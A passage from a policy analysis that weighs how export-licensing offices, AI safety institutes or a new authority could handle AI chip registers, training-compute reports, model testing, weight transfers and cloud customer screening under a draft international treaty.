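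Licensing chip exports would require the fewest changes. The office would have few suppliers to watch. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, according to Belfield, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. Officers would still struggle to verify what happens to the chips after delivery.

A register of chip holdings would give inspectors a record to compare with what they found. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year. Avellar and Grunewald expect their methods for checking exported chips to be useful for monitoring international agreements too.

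The workload depends on who has to report. Belfield would begin with six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This is a sensible minimum, but it leaves out AMD, whose chips BIS has approved for several large Chinese buyers. TSMC would report those chips leaving its factory, but not who eventually owned them. Chips made in China would be missing unless China kept its own register.

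The draft treaty would go much further, requiring every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies applies from about 758 H100s, a threshold about 47 times the treaty's. Governments would have 120 days to compile a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers, and would then update it at least every 90 days. An office that took on this work would be dealing with universities and small companies that had never applied for an export licence.

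Export control law does not cover a company that buys chips in Texas and trains a model there. This is a large gap, since American companies train many of the most capable models in the United States. But a licensing office can enforce other laws. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Commerce Department wrote regulations for American companies. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them, and companies that export nothing may still have to declare their activities and admit international inspectors. BIS describes its task as ensuring "an effective export control and treaty compliance system".

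A legislature could pass a similar act for chips. The licensing office could reasonably keep the register, because it already receives export records and would only have to add domestic sales. Without the act, the register would cover foreign buyers but omit the largest domestic ones, and other parties to an agreement would be unlikely to accept that.

### Training reports and model tests

In October 2023, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above a threshold, and cloud companies to report very large clusters of chips. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, not export control law, though BIS drafted the detailed reporting rule. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari concludes that such reporting proved administratively possible, but that nobody had tested whether companies with a reason to lie would report accurately.

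The number of reports would depend on the threshold. At 10^26 operations, Belfield expected only a few companies to need oversight, each once or twice a year. The draft treaty would require a report before any run above 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s can complete in about a week. A company with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would reach the treaty's absolute limit of 10^24 operations in about 29 days. At these levels, a national office could receive thousands of reports a year.

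Each report would include the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. A licensing officer could check that a report was complete, but probably couldn't tell whether the code would do what the developer said, or whether the developer had split one large run into several small ones.

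The available technical checks do not remove the need for specialists. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now, but these records don't cover computers that a developer owns and runs itself. Chips that count their own operations would be more reliable, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. None of the EU, the United States and Britain has an independent technical way to verify the training computation that companies report. Until one exists, whichever body the government gives this duty should have staff who can read training code.

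Testing models before release has even less in common with export licensing. A test can take place entirely within one country, and its result doesn't depend on who buys the model. The British AI Security Institute does this testing by agreement with developers and has no legal power to require it.

Testers also have to know that the model they examined is the one the company releases. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a protected area of the chip, where only code that both sides have approved can operate. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a determined government, and they say the science of evaluation is at an early stage. A licensing office could use a test result as evidence but has no particular advantage in producing one.

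### Weights and remote access

Sending model weights to a foreign company resembles an ordinary export, because licensing officers can investigate the recipient. Defining which models need a licence is difficult, and the repealed American control list entry based on training computation offers little help.

Licensing would also do nothing to stop the theft of model weights. In 2024, Belfield reported that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none could be expected to stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees from stealing them. An agreement that aimed to keep weights from unauthorised users would need security rules for domestic developers, and security specialists to check that developers follow them.

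Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss a technical measure called model locking, which would make licensing more effective. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and the model would run only on authorised chips. If a regulator held the decryption keys, it could release one for the recipient's chips after the licensing office approved a transfer. A stolen copy would not run without a key. The measure would not stop the developer from misusing its own model. Estimates of the development time range from one to five years.

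The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to rented chips relies on what Morrison Foerster call an end-use control, which restricts what the owner of the chips may do with them. This works only for governments that can attach conditions to the chips. It also leaves open whether a licensing office can control access to a model running in its own country, which was the legal problem with the letters of June 2026.

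Banking offers a better model for screening cloud customers than case-by-case licensing. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious activity, and regulators examine whether the banks' systems for doing this work. In 2024 the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failures in these checks, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues. Cloud companies could screen their customers in the same way. The licensing office would decide which customers needed a licence, and auditors would examine the companies' screening.

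A customer could still rent a permitted amount from each of several providers. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to track each customer's use and issue warnings as that use approached a threshold. Someone would have to add up the figures across providers, and a licensing office could do so if the law required providers to report them.

### Promoting exports while controlling them

In the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and China, the office that licenses dual-use exports is in or under a ministry that also promotes exports. The American announcement of the rule on remote access shows the conflict between these aims, since it introduced new restrictions on chips and also committed the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The conflict is sharper for H200 sales to China, because the American government takes a share of the proceeds and each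 refusal therefore costs the Treasury money.

Giving licensing to a defence ministry would not necessarily produce better decisions. A defence ministry gets the blame if a dangerous sale goes through but loses little if a harmless one is blocked, so it has reason to refuse too many. The IAEA both promotes nuclear energy and checks for misuse, and this has not made its inspections worthless, although its inspectors do not gain from any particular sale.

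The conflict matters more for some duties than others. A trade ministry has little reason to falsify a register of chips, but it has a strong reason to want favourable test results for a model that its country's companies hope to sell. The testers should therefore not report to officials responsible for those sales. For chip exports, the best protection is probably to give other departments the right to take disputes to a higher level. US departments formally have this right, but it is not always enough if, as unnamed sources told The Information, officials pressed staff to approve H200 exports over other departments' objections.

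### Safety institutes, a new authority or a joint decision

A government could give all the duties to its AI safety institute. Institutes have the testers that licensing offices lack, and several already work together. But the international network that Belfield describes had only ten countries and the EU, compared with 42 states in Wassenaar, so most Wassenaar members would have to set up an institute or rely on the EU's. Developers might also be less willing to show unfinished models to an institute that could block a sale. In the United States, a further problem is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department and answers to the same secretary as BIS.

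A new national AI authority could be independent of the trade ministry. In 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing regime for AI under an independent oversight body, according to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023). Such a body would be well suited to handling training reports, which need new legislation anyway. But it would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the institutes and the AI companies, and smaller countries might not be able to staff one. It could also take years to become effective. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but states did not agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s. And unless the government also moved export licensing to the new authority, the authority would still have to work with the existing office on every foreign sale.

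The remaining option is a joint arrangement, in which technical bodies determine what a chip or model can do and the licensing office decides who may have it. Licensing offices already work this way. British energy officials advise on nuclear goods, and an independent laboratory tests H200 chips while BIS assesses the buyer.

GAO recorded complaints about BIS over missing information and licence conditions dropped without consultation. To avoid the same problems, a joint arrangement for AI would need to give the testers the full application and require their agreement before anyone relaxed a condition on a model's safeguards.

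The American rule that treats a department as having no objection if it doesn't respond within 30 days would also need to change. The rule is tolerable when a department is asked whether it knows anything bad about a buyer, but if it is asked whether a model can write working attacks on a power grid, it may be silent only because the tests are unfinished. The application should wait for the test results, with a longer time limit, and the testers should have to explain any delay.

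Emergencies would need a separate rule. The office could suspend access to a model at once, but the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless the testers confirmed the danger, much as temporary threshold changes would under the draft treaty. During the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026, this rule would have given officials a reason to obtain a test result they could show to the company. It would not have shortened the shutdown, since the government lifted the controls after 18 days.

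Countries without an institute could accept test results from another member's institute, much as EU governments already pool their expertise on surveillance technology. A licensing office in Latvia could then rely on a British or German test of the model and spend its own time checking the exporter's customer, who may be unknown to officials in London or Berlin.
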